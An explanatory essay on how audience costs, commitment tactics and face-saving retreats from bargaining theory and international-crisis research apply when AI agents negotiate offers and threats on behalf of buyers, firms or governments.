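# Audience Costs, Face-Saving Exits and Backing Down When AI Agents Negotiate for Principals

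## What it means to let an AI agent bargain for someone

An AI negotiating agent is software, today usually built around a large language model, that exchanges offers with another party on behalf of a person, a firm or a government. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents more broadly, as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to achieve the goals of human principals. They list negotiation among the tasks of such agents, along with search, communication and the transaction itself.

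Lawyers, brokers and diplomats have bargained for others for centuries, and theorists have long studied how a go-between changes the bargaining. Much of that work concerns what happens when a party has announced a position, the other side has not yielded, and the party would now do better to drop it. Sometimes the party can back down easily, but pride, instructions or onlookers can make retreat so difficult that the two sides reach no agreement. Using an AI agent as the go-between could make backing down easier or harder, and there are good reasons to expect either.

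### A buyer, an agent and a final price

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) uses the example of a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who hopes to pay $16,000. Suppose this buyer has an AI agent and the seller would rather keep the house than take less than $15,000. The buyer tells the agent to pay at most $16,000, and the agent writes to the seller that $16,000 is its final price.

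The buyer is the *principal*, the party that someone or something else bargains for, and the software is the *agent*. The *mandate* is the principal's instructions and limits for the agent, in this case "this house, at most $16,000". A party's *reservation value* is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal, which is about $20,000 for the buyer and $15,000 for the seller. The buyer has set the mandate's limit $4,000 below the reservation value, hoping to keep the difference. Any price between $15,000 and $20,000 would leave both sides better off than no sale, so if the talks collapse, they end in an *impasse*, a failure to agree even though a deal that both sides preferred to no deal was available.

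A *threat* is a conditional announcement of something unwelcome ("accept by Friday or I buy the house next door"), and a *promise* is a conditional announcement of something welcome ("accept by Friday and I pay in cash"). A party makes a *commitment* when it removes or penalises one of its own later options, whatever the other side does. The agent attempts this when it declares a final price. *Backing down* means giving up a demand or not carrying out a threat after announcing it. The agent backs down if it pays $17,000 after all, or if Friday passes and it keeps negotiating for the same house.

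The seller may have reason to doubt a buyer who calls an offer final. The seller may know that the buyer would pay $18,000 rather than lose the house, and the buyer may know that the seller, who is asking $19,000, would take $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Schelling pointed out that at every price in this range, at least one party would have conceded more, and the other party knows it. Reasoning about what each side wants therefore does not determine a price. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, above all the tactic of giving up one's own freedom to concede.

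### The game of chicken

Schelling's opening examples include two trucks full of dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. Game theorists call this situation *chicken*, after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver would most like the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash.

The house sale has the same structure once both sides have named a price. Suppose the buyer's agent demands $16,000, the seller demands $19,000, and they will settle on $17,500 if both give way. The table shows each side's gain compared with no sale.

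| | Seller gives way | Seller holds at $19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer gives way** | Price $17,500: buyer gains $2,500, seller gains $2,500 | Price $19,000: buyer gains $1,000, seller gains $4,000 |
| **Buyer holds at $16,000** | Price $16,000: buyer gains $4,000, seller gains $1,000 | No sale: both gain $0 |

Neither side has a move that is always best. The buyer does better by holding if the seller will give way, getting $4,000 instead of $2,500, and by giving way if the seller will hold, getting $1,000 instead of nothing. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which each side chooses its move with certainty. The buyer wins in one and the seller in the other, and the payoffs favour neither outcome.

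In a third stable outcome, each side chooses at random and holds firm with probability 0.6. Holding firm then earns an average of 0.4 × $4,000 = $1,600, and giving way earns 0.4 × $2,500 + 0.6 × $1,000, which is also $1,600, so neither side can gain by changing how often it holds firm. But both sides hold firm 36% of the time, and the house then stays unsold even though everyone is rational and knows all the figures. Each side averages $1,600, compared with the $2,500 it would have received if they had agreed to split the difference.

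Now suppose one driver pulls out the steering wheel and throws it from the car where the other can see it. The equivalent in the house sale is an agent that cannot go above $16,000 and a buyer who cannot be reached until the talks end. This removes the upper row of the table, so the seller can choose only between gaining $1,000 and gaining nothing. The seller takes the $1,000, and the buyer wins because they have fewer options than before.

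*Strategic moves and commitment* states that a commitment works only if it is observable and irreversible. A seller who does not know that the agent's limit is fixed may hold at $19,000, and both sides lose. A seller who suspects that one telephone call would raise the limit has good reason to wait for the call. An AI agent can easily meet only one of these conditions. A limit in its private instructions may be impossible to change during a negotiation and still not help the principal, because the seller has only the agent's word for it.

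Both sides can also use the tactic. Schelling imagined two parties who bargain by post, each able to make an offer absolutely binding by signing it. If both sign before either letter arrives, they have bound themselves to incompatible prices and there is no sale. Only the lower right cell of the table is then possible. Two firms are in much the same position if they fix their agents' limits before the talks and don't intervene afterward.

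### How much people delegate today

Large firms already use AI agents to bargain with suppliers. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Walmart uses a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts for equipment it uses itself rather than goods it sells. Walmart said the chatbot had helped it negotiate with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announces a research competition that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, names the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as other users.

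Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that some online shops let consumers' AI agents in while others, including Amazon, block them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) had described the same split a month earlier and said that pressure from shoppers was building. Paying a posted price involves no bargaining, so the clearest cases of agents haggling for private individuals still come from experiments. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a week-long market in which agents traded the belongings of 69 employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents haggled over books for employees in six offices.

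These arrangements differ in how much authority the software has, and for backing down that difference matters more than the kind of goods.

Sometimes an AI only *advises*. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics, describes a health company whose digital adviser helps human negotiators weigh market conditions, pricing models and procurement terms. People still make the offers. If such a system recommends $16,000 and the buyer calls that price final, the buyer has made that commitment and would be the one backing down from it.

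An AI may *negotiate within limits*, making the offers and declarations while the principal can still change its mandate or refuse to sign. How to draw up such an arrangement is an open practical problem. Colliander (2026) writes in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish article relaying Financial Times reporting, that Anthropic has consulted law firms about agents that negotiate for people. The company has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. It is also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal during the talks. Each check gives the principal a chance to reconsider a position before it becomes hard to abandon.

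Or an AI may *execute* a deal or a threat by itself. In Project Deal, no human intervened once trading had begun. The agents didn't ask their principals to approve sales or consult them during bidding wars, though Anthropic said this isn't how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world. The house buyer's agent would have the same power if it could sign the contract, or carry out its threat to put a deposit on the house next door at the Friday deadline. It would then have acted before the buyer considered whether to back down.

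Supplier negotiation probably falls between limited and full authority. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) says that the resulting contracts are real and their terms binding, and that companies are still working out how much authority to give the software.

### Two rival answers

Delegating a negotiation to an AI agent can harden a position if the agent simply applies its mandate. A human negotiator who has called $16,000 final may lose heart an hour before the deadline, come to like the seller, or worry about explaining a lost house to the family. The agent has none of these reasons to give way. Its firmness helps the buyer as long as the seller can see it and is still free to concede, but it hurts both parties when the seller has the same kind of agent. The effect depends on the system, and a language model that softens when the other side asks nicely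 would not produce it.

The opposite answer is that delegation makes it easier to back down, because the principal stays at a distance. Since it was the agent that told the seller $16,000 was final, the buyer can call the seller, explain that the software was too strict, and settle at $17,500 without going back on anything the buyer personally said. On this view, the agent shields the principal from the embarrassment of the failed bluff, and the principal still gets the house.

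Both answers start from the separation between principal and agent, but one works better when the principal can easily override the agent and the other when the principal cannot. If the seller knows that the buyer can freely override the agent, the agent's final price is only an opening position, and the seller does well to wait. If the buyer cannot override the agent, the price is credible, but the buyer cannot step in to save the sale if the seller turns out to be committed too. A principal can therefore have some of each advantage but not all of both. The balance depends largely on who may change the mandate during the talks and whether the other side knows it. It also depends on whether observers treat the agent's words as the principal's.

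### From crises between states to commerce

Most of the theory behind these answers comes from the study of crises between states. Schelling's essay covered house prices, wages and nuclear retaliation, but the later literature concentrated on war. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling dealt with threats that are hard to make believable. Nobody supposed that Churchill had recalculated the consequences before saying that the British would fight on the beaches, whereas declaring war on Germany over Poland was a matter of policy. This difficulty is smaller in commerce, where the usual threat is to walk away. A buyer with another house in view loses little by doing so and needs no special device to be believed.

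The stakes also differ, and the game of chicken shows how much that matters. In the house sale, a failed deal cost nothing. If it instead costs each side $100,000 and the other payoffs stay the same, the probability that a given side holds firm drops from 60% to about 1.5% in the equilibrium where both sides randomize. Both then hold firm roughly once in 4,700 encounters. Crisis theory deals with such rare, ruinous failures. A firm that bargains with 2,000 suppliers can expect many failures, most of them cheap, and may reasonably accept some impasses in exchange for a reputation for firmness.

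Commercial deals can also be enforced in court. Once the buyer's agent has validly accepted a price, the seller can enforce the sale, so an agent's acceptance may be much harder to take back than its refusal. Between states the reverse is often closer to the truth, because no court can compel a government to keep an agreement and a public refusal may be awkward to reverse. The binding supplier contracts make it seem clearer than it is how far the law will hold people to what their software agrees to. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf did not yet exist.

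The largest difference is probably the audience. The political scientist James Fearon's model of international crises rests on *audience costs*, the losses that observers impose on a negotiator who announces a position and then abandons it. Voters, rivals and allies watch when a government retreats, but a house buyer may have no audience. Some commercial bargainers do have a kind of audience. Schelling observed that a party with many other negotiations under way can cite them as a reason for refusing a concession in this one, and a retailer with thousands of suppliers can plausibly do the same if those suppliers would hear of the concession. But observers in a market do not always want firmness. One participant in Project Deal told the agent to be accommodating because the other traders were coworkers and it was important not to seem a haggler, so the embarrassment would have come from holding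 out rather than from giving way.

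## How a public threat becomes costly to withdraw

A head of government who threatens war on television and then does nothing may lose the next election. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that this danger can work in the leader's favour. A leader who would lose a lot by retreating has good reason to carry out the threat, and an opponent who understands this has good reason to give way. Fearon counted as an audience cost only the additional loss that comes from having made the threat. The harm from losing a disputed territory, for example, is excluded because a leader would suffer it even without having made a threat.

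### A numerical example

Suppose two states dispute a strip of territory worth 10 to each of them. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the territory (worth 5 on average) and loses 9 in lives and money, for a net of −4. If one side gives way, it gets 0 and the other gets the territory. One state, the threatener, announces that it will attack unless the other, the target, concedes the territory. If the target resists, the threatener must attack or back down. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz, 2009) uses the same sequence of moves in a simple model of a military crisis.

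Solving such a game starts with the last move. If nobody is watching, the threatener would get −4 from fighting and 0 from retreating, so it retreats. The target can predict this, so it resists, and the threat achieves nothing.

Now suppose voters impose a loss of 6 on a leader who threatens and then retreats. Retreating is worth −6 and fighting is still worth −4, so the leader will fight if the target refuses to concede. The target chooses between conceding, worth 0, and war, worth −4, so it concedes. The leader gains 10 and never incurs the loss of 6. The result would be the same with any audience cost above 4, but below 4 the leader would rather retreat than fight, so the threat would be empty.

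The target may have an audience too. If its leader has sworn never to give up the territory and would also lose 6 by conceding it, conceding is worth −6 to the target, so it prefers to fight. Both sides now prefer war to backing down, and they fight over a territory that neither thought was worth a war before their leaders made these public commitments.

The table compares the two situations, assuming the states split the territory if both give way. Each figure is one side's payoff.

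| | Other side gives way | Other side holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **No audience costs:** give way | 5 | 0 |
| **No audience costs:** hold firm | 10 | −4 |
| **Audience cost of 6 on each side:** give way | −1 | −6 |
| **Audience cost of 6 on each side:** hold firm | 10 | −4 |

Audience costs change the game of chicken so that each side does better by holding firm whatever the other does. Both would still prefer the split, at −1 each, to the war at −4, but a side that moves towards the split risks ending up with −6. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It is harder to escape than chicken because no outcome in which someone gives way is stable. Lowering the audience costs below 4 would turn it back into chicken.

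### How the cost grows during a crisis

In Fearon's model, a leader's audience cost builds up for as long as the public confrontation lasts, rather than all at once in a single speech. Özyurt (2014) restates the game in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*. At every moment, each state can attack, quit or escalate, and escalating may just mean staying in the dispute. If either side attacks, the crisis ends in war. If a state quits, its opponent gets the prize and the quitter incurs an audience cost of *c* × *t*, where *t* is the time since the dispute became public and *c* is the rate at which that state's audience costs rise.

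If the prize is the same 10 and the war payoff the same −4, but state A's audience cost rises by 2 a day and state B's by 1, then after two days A would rather fight than quit. B reaches that point only after four days. If both know all of this, B can see that A will not back down from day two onward, and that B will then have to quit and incur an audience cost of 2. B does better to quit at the outset and incur none, so it loses the territory because its voters are slower to punish.

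States rarely know this much about each other. In Fearon's version, each side knows how much it would suffer from a war but not how much the other would. This makes the crisis a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up and waiting harms both.

B will keep waiting only if there is enough chance that A is about to quit. Each extra day adds *c*<sub>B</sub> to B's audience cost if it quits later, but if A quits first, B wins the prize and avoids that cost entirely. The expected loss and gain from waiting balance when A quits at a rate of *c*<sub>B</sub> / (*v* + *c*<sub>B</sub>*t*) per day, where *v* is the value of the prize. The same reasoning with A's audience cost gives B's rate. With the numbers above, A's rate starts at 10% a day and B's at 20%. By day three, they have fallen to about 8% and 12.5%. States that fear war drop out along the way, so each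 side has more and more reason to think that a remaining opponent means to fight.

Eventually the crisis reaches a point after which neither side will quit, because every state that would rather accept its audience cost than fight has already quit. Suppose each side's loss from war is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. A is still in the crisis on day *t* with probability 10 / (10 + *t*), and the probability that A would rather fight than quit on that day is 2*t* / 10. These probabilities are equal at about 3.7 days, and any state that has not quit by then will fight.

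There is a 73% chance that A is a state that will never quit, compared with 37% for B. B is at a disadvantage and gives in at the start of the crisis with a probability that is, coincidentally, also 37%. Neither side is willing to quit 27% of the time, and war follows. In this model, the public confrontation gives each side honest information about the other, but it does so by making retreat so damaging that some pairs of states end up fighting.

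Fearon concluded that once a crisis has begun, publicly known military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down, because both sides took them into account when they decided to enter it. Who backs down depends on the relative size of the two sides' audience costs, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to do so. Fearon's example of such a side was a democracy.

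A punishing audience is not always an advantage, though. Özyurt added to Fearon's game a probability *z* that each side is stubborn and will never quit, whatever a war would cost. Suppose the prize is worth *v*, war costs each side *w*, and the sides differ only in how fast their audience costs rise. The side with the faster-rising cost then has the advantage only when *v*/*w* is greater than *z*/(1 − *z*). With a prize of 10 and a war cost of 4, the chance of stubbornness must be below about 71%. With a prize of 2 and the same war cost, the limit falls to a third.

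In Özyurt's model, the side whose audience costs rise slowly quits at a faster rate, so each day it stays is stronger evidence that it is stubborn, and its opponent becomes convinced sooner. Özyurt also found that a high audience cost at the start of the crisis always helps, but one that rises quickly may not. An AI agent that cannot depart from its mandate behaves much like the stubborn negotiator in this model. If such agents became common, a principal could expect to gain less from risking public embarrassment, particularly in disputes over small sums.

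### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can show that a threat is serious. A leader who *ties hands* faces a penalty only for failing to follow through, as with audience costs. A leader who *sinks costs* immediately spends money that cannot be recovered, for example by mobilising troops.

In the numerical example, if the threatener spends 6 on mobilisation, retreating is worth −6 and fighting is worth −10. Fighting is still worse by 4, as it was before the mobilisation. The spending can influence the target only as evidence of how much the threatener values the territory, since a state that valued it at 5 would not spend 6 to get it. An audience cost of 6, by contrast, does change the later choice, because the leader incurs it only after a retreat.

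Tying hands also leaves the threatener with more if the target concedes. A threatener who tied hands keeps the full 10, while one who mobilised is left with 4. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though it creates a greater risk of war. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, so a leader who has spent resources on the signal or staked a reputation on it fights when challenged.

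Many real moves both sink costs and tie hands. Troops at a border cost money every day, and bringing them home without having gained anything is embarrassing. In the house sale from the previous section, paying for a survey of the house next door sinks a cost and shows the seller that the buyer has a real alternative. Telling everyone in the village that $16,000 is the limit ties the buyer's hands.

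### Why an audience would punish retreat

Voters may have no good reason to mind when a leader backs down from a threat. A bluff that fails may have been a sensible gamble, and retreating from a bad war is usually better than fighting it. Tomz notes that, for these reasons, some scholars expected voters not to punish the leader at all, and that Stephen Walt suggested the public might even reward a leader for trying.

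Fearon relied on what he took to be a historical norm, that publics punish leaders more for deploying troops and then conceding than for conceding outright. Others have tried to explain the norm. People may dislike a leader who says one thing and does another, and they may also care about the country's reputation. Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith argued in 2002 that a country gains from being believed in negotiations, so its citizens have reason to remove a leader who has made the country's word worthless. Smith had earlier proposed that voters treat a failed threat as a sign of incompetence, because a capable leader would have known when not to make one.

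A leader who backs down may also be unpopular for having made the threat. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) called this a *belligerence cost* and separated it from the *inconsistency cost* of breaking one's word. A leader who has made a threat should follow through if voters mainly object to broken promises, but doing so will not win back voters who mainly object to threats.

*Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* offers a different explanation, in which citizens care about policy outcomes rather than consistency for its own sake, yet can still punish leaders who back down. The numerical example helps show how this could be rational. If voters are known to punish retreat, their leader's threat is believable and they get the territory without a war. They get nothing if they are known to forgive. If the leader does retreat, they lose little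 by voting for a challenger who would govern equally well. A citizen could therefore always vote out leaders who back down and still prefer, when the moment comes, that the leader not fight. If the model is right, researchers cannot infer people's preferences about war and peace directly from how they reward and punish leaders.

### What survey experiments found

Tomz published the best-known test of audience costs in 2007. A nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out of the conflict, and the other half read that the president threatened to use force but did not follow through. The invader took over its neighbour in both versions, so the broken threat was the only systematic difference between the groups. 33% disapproved of the president who stayed out and 49%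 disapproved of the one who made the empty threat, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22).

This experiment established that people disapprove of empty threats, but it did not establish whether retreat is worse for a leader than war, and Fearon's argument depends on that comparison. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) measured approval of the president after every possible outcome of the crisis. Their first experiment, on 10,400 people in 2006, varied how the president worded the threat. In their second, on 2,500 people in October 2008, some respondents read that the president went to war. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) recruited 2,226 people online in 2014 and added a scenario in which the president promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it.

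| Percentage approving of a president who | Stayed out | Threatened, then backed down | Threatened, then fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and Vavreck, 2006, vague threat | 40 | 25 | not tested |
| Trager and Vavreck, 2006, specific threat | 40 | 16 | not tested |
| Trager and Vavreck, 2008 | 35 | 24 | 55 if the war succeeded, 40 if it failed |
| Levy and colleagues, 2014 | 51 | 29 | 53 (outcome of the war not given) |

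Backing down from a specific threat, which committed the US military to act, lowered the president's approval by 24 points. That was about nine points more than backing down from a vague threat that the United States "will not tolerate" the invasion. The difference supports Fearon's assumption that leaders can choose how much they have at stake before any fighting begins. Tomz's earlier experiments had supported it less well because, as Trager and Vavreck point out, a display of force before the fighting did not measurably increase the audience cost of a verbal threat.

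The comparison with war is more alarming. Respondents in 2008 read about a failed war that lasted twelve months, killed over 4,000 American troops and did not drive the invader out. Even so, 40% approved of the president who fought it, compared with 24% for the president who made the same threat and backed down. In the numerical example, this corresponds to an audience cost above 4. A president who looked only at approval ratings would have fought a war that was certain to fail. However, respondents read a short text once, which is very different from following a year of casualty reports, and they did not vote.

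Levy and colleagues used their additional groups to test whether people care about consistency itself. If they do, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out and then fights. Among respondents who read that the president used force, approval was 53% when the president had threatened to do so and 41% when the president had promised not to. This 12-point penalty for "backing in" was smaller than the 22-point penalty for "backing out" of a threat.

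After either kind of broken commitment, respondents were over 30 percentage points more likely to doubt that other countries would believe future American threats and promises. Backing out also made them over 30 points more likely to see the president as incompetent, compared with 8 points for backing in. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may hear an unspoken "at this time" in a promise to stay out, which would make breaking it seem less inconsistent. They also found that a suitable excuse can eliminate the penalty for backing out.

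Kertzer and Brutger objected that the usual experiment compares a president who threatens and backs down with one who stays out, which combines the effect of making a threat with the effect of breaking it. The course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* therefore describe the treatment as having a "double-barreled" effect. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that standard experiments may exaggerate how much people care about inconsistency, and that how much it matters depends on which constituency a leader has to please.

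In the figures from Levy and colleagues, approval was 51% for staying out and 53% for threatening and then fighting, so threats were not unpopular on average as long as the president kept them. Nearly all the approval lost by backing down therefore seems to come from the failure to follow through. This comparison is rough, because some people may have approved of the fighting but not the threat. An average can also hide hawks who liked the threat and doves who disliked it. A leader who depends on doves may lose support by threatening and gain little by carrying out the threat.

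### The historical record

Evidence from real crises is much harder to interpret. Leaders who expect to be punished heavily for an empty threat will avoid making one, so the retreats that historians can study come disproportionately from leaders who expected little punishment. Suppose the audience cost is 6 in some countries and 1 in others. If only leaders in the second group bluff, every failed bluff on record will have an audience cost of about 1, and a researcher who averages them will conclude that audience costs hardly exist. Survey experiments avoid this selection problem by randomly assigning whether the leader backs down, but the crises they describe are imaginary.

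Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, tried to deal with the problem by including the selection in their model. They treated international disputes as a game that countries play over time, and estimated the audience costs that best account for the recorded behaviour if every country follows an equilibrium strategy. Their *Supplementary Appendix* gives each country's estimate and standard error. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the game describes the way states choose, and a different game could produce different estimates from the same disputes.

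Historians and political scientists who have examined individual crises are less convinced by audience cost theory. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs had affected the outcome. They deliberately chose cases that should have favoured the theory, such as the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved a clear ultimatum. They found no clear case of the ideal evidence, a public that opposed military action but punished its leader for threatening it and not following through.

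Part of their explanation is that leaders rarely make the kind of threat that the theory requires. An earlier study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threats in twentieth-century crises that created a new commitment. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" and left the time, place and nature of the response open. Those who issued clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight. A prudent leader will also usually want to learn how determined the opponent is before committing.

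Snyder and Borghard also doubt that the public cares much about the broken threat itself. In 1898, during a confrontation with France over Fashoda on the Nile, the British prime minister Lord Salisbury published his government's uncompromising diplomatic correspondence. He would have suffered politically for retreating even if he had published nothing, although observers thought the publication had committed him to standing firm. The British public was already furious about the French advance, and cabinet hardliners were already pressing Salisbury, who was himself inclined to be more flexible. A leader who declines a challenge without having made a threat may also lose face, so the additional loss from breaking a threat could be small.

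The theory also depends on the adversary, who "has to understand" that the democratic leaders would find it hard to give way, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted in *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*. Surveys of voters cannot test this requirement. In 2012 Trachtenberg examined crises between great powers, at least one of them a democracy, that ended without war, and found little sign that adversaries reasoned this way. Snyder and Borghard add that people tend to see an opponent as more unified than it is and to attribute its behaviour to character rather than domestic pressure. An authoritarian leader may not think about the other side's voters.

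Branislav Slantchev, a political scientist who works on formal models of war, replied that some of this criticism targets claims the theory does not make. He argues that the theory does not specify which political systems can generate audience costs, so evidence that democracies rarely use them does not refute it. Fearon had suggested democracies as the natural example, but Özyurt calls this a plausible working hypothesis rather than part of the mechanism. Leaders' reluctance to make clear threats is also consistent with the theory, since they would have reason to avoid threats they could be punished for breaking. Snyder and Borghard anticipated this defence and object that leaders who never risk punishment cannot be using that risk to make their threats believable.

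Tomz has some evidence about what politicians expect. In 2006, researchers interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons and gave 47 of them a version of the crisis scenario. Among those who read about an empty threat, 59% thought that most British voters would disapprove of the prime minister's handling of the situation, compared with 15% among those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. The sample was small and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 19 to 66 points, but even the lower end suggests that politicians take the danger seriously. They were less sure that it is unique to democracies. When asked who would be more likely to lose power after backing down, 46% chose the democratic leader and 32% the dictator. Several pointed out that a dictator depends on looking strong.

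The experiments and the historical cases are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Trager and Vavreck found that abandoning a specific threat carries much higher audience costs than abandoning a vague one, and Snyder and Diesing found that leaders prefer to be vague. A leader who expects to be punished for breaking an ultimatum has good reason not to issue one. Audience costs are therefore probably real but seldom large in practice, because leaders who would face them choose their words carefully. Evidence about opponents is still missing. Surveys can show that voters punish retreat and that politicians fear it, but neither makes a threat more credible unless the target knows about it.

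### When an AI agent's threat has an audience

In all these experiments, a president or prime minister made the threat in person. When an AI agent makes the threat, the principal incurs an audience cost only if other people see it, treat it as the principal's own, and notice when the principal withdraws it.

Many threats made by AI agents will have no audience. The house buyer's agent writes to the seller that $16,000 is final, and nobody else reads the message. If the agent later pays $17,000, the seller knows the first figure was not final but cannot punish the buyer if they will never deal with each other again. A retailer whose chatbot negotiates with 2,000 suppliers also has no audience as long as each supplier sees only its own conversation. Private threats can still work for other reasons. An agent gains an audience if it posts its limit in a marketplace where other sellers can read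 it, or if suppliers tell each other what it said. The other side must also know about the audience, since it will not yield to pressure it is unaware of.

Leaders also protect themselves by being vague, and an agent can do the same by calling $16,000 "the best I can do at the moment". An agent that writes "$16,000 is final and the offer ends on Friday" has made the kind of specific commitment that Trager and Vavreck found most damaging to break. A principal who gives an agent a precise limit and a deadline, but doesn't tell it how to word them, may end up with a more specific public commitment than a careful politician would have made.

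Observers must also connect the threat with the principal. They probably punish a retreat because they think someone breaks promises, bluffs badly or should not have made the threat. If they think the software came up with the ultimatum by itself, they may judge the software instead, though whom they actually blame is an empirical question. The link to the principal is clearest when the AI only advises and the buyer announces the final price personally. It is also fairly clear when the principal has published the agent's mandate, because observers can then see that the refusal to go higher is the principal's decision. It is weakest when an agent with wide discretion chooses its own tactics.

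Finally, somebody has to notice the retreat. Snyder and Borghard suspect that surveys exaggerate audience costs because respondents read about the threat and the failure to carry it out in the same short text, whereas news coverage may never mention the two together. In commerce, a retreat is even harder to notice. A rival seller would have to remember that an agent called $16,000 final in March and then learn that the house went for $17,000 in May, and sale prices are often confidential. An agent can also let a deadline pass without comment and resume the talks with a new offer. But software is good at keeping track of such things. If sellers used agents that stored every "final" offer and compared it with the price eventually paid, buyers could find it harder to bluff than they do with human sellers.

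A firm loses less by retreating from its agent's public threat if people are less likely to see the threat, attribute it to the firm or notice the retreat. Suppose the firm would lose 6 units by retreating if all three were certain, and 4 by carrying out the threat. If each instead has an independent probability of 90%, the expected loss from retreating is 6 × 0.9³, or about 4.4, so the firm will carry out the threat. At 85%, the expected loss is about 3.7, so the firm will back down. An opponent who knows these figures will concede at 90% and resist at 85%.

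## Delegation as a way of binding oneself

A government can make a threat harder to withdraw by announcing it on television. One way for a house buyer with no audience to make an offer of $16,000 final is to send an agent who has no power to pay more. Schelling described a buyer's agent whose board of directors has authorised a price of $16,000 and no more, and cannot legally meet again for several months. The seller knows this, and so has no reason to argue for a higher price, as he might with an agent who had full authority.

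Schelling found the same tactic in politics and labour relations. American diplomats can hold a position more easily if a law fixes it and Congress will not reconvene in time to change the law. Before wage talks, union officials may tell their members that management can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less. They then cannot accept $1.60 without risking their posts.

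An agent can also bind a principal by having different incentives. A driver who threatens to sue over a small accident may be bluffing, but an insurance company has to think about its reputation in later settlements. An AI vendor whose system bargains for thousands of customers might be in a similar position if sellers learn that the system never exceeds a limit. A vendor that charges for each completed deal has the opposite incentive. Schelling noted that agents sometimes gain more from reaching an agreement than from getting good terms.

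Contracts with outsiders bind less than they seem to. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, leaving the third party with nothing. The bet protects the buyer only if the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal.

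### Splitting 100 between two firms

Suppose firms A and B must divide 100 and get nothing if they don't agree. A's agent has a mandate to accept nothing below 70. If B knows this and A cannot change the mandate, B takes 30. If B's agent has the same mandate, the demands total 140 and the talks fail.

A could still save the deal by overriding its agent and accepting 30. Its *revocation cost* is what it loses by overriding a mandate or withdrawing a commitment, which might be a cancellation fee, a loss of reputation or the trouble of persuading a board. Revoking is worthwhile for A only if this cost is below 30. A ends up with 10 if the cost is 20, but would end up with −10 if it were 40, in which case A prefers the impasse.

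A also has to consider that B might revoke first. The table is based on the assumption that if both firms revoke, they split the 100 evenly and each pays its own revocation cost.

| Revocation costs | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 for both | Neither revokes | 0 each |
| 20 for A, 40 for B | A revokes and accepts 30 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| 20 for both | Each waits for the other to revoke | 10 and 70 if one does, 0 each if neither does |

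When revoking costs each firm 20, the firms are playing chicken. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each refuses to revoke with probability 0.8, so the talks fail 64% of the time. If revoking were free, each would refuse with probability 0.4, and the talks would fail 16% of the time. A cost of 20 is therefore too small to rule out revoking but quadruples the risk that the talks fail.

A's demand for 70 is not fully credible even if revoking its agent's mandate costs A 40. If B has no mandate of its own and can make a final offer, it can offer 41. A would accept, because paying 40 to override its agent leaves it with 1 rather than nothing. Without A's mandate, B could have offered 1 and left A just as well off, so the 40 comes out of B's share without benefiting A. Against such an opponent, the demand is fully credible only if revoking the mandate costs at least 70.

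### Deals that need approval at home

A negotiator may also be unable to concede because other people have to approve the result. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a *two-level game*. Negotiators reach a provisional agreement with each other, and each side's constituents then accept or reject it. Putnam called this approval *ratification*, whether it is a vote in a parliament or just the cooperation of a labour union. A side's *win-set* is the set of all agreements its constituents would approve.

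A small win-set can help a negotiator. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In the example of dividing 100, suppose B's owners will approve any deal that gives B at least 30, and A's shareholders will approve any deal that gives A at least 40. A can then get anything from 40 to 70. If A requires a larger majority and its minimum rises to 60, the range narrows to 60–70, which is better for A. But if A requires unanimity and the most demanding shareholder insists on 75, no deal is possible.

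Ratification also creates a risk that a negotiator will promise something and be unable to deliver it. Putnam called this *involuntary defection*, as opposed to breaking a promise out of self-interest. For example, the Japanese prime minister Sato made President Nixon a promise about textiles but could not get it approved at home. The other side may be unable to tell an honest failure from a pretended one, and may insist that a negotiator obtain some room for manoeuvre before the talks begin.

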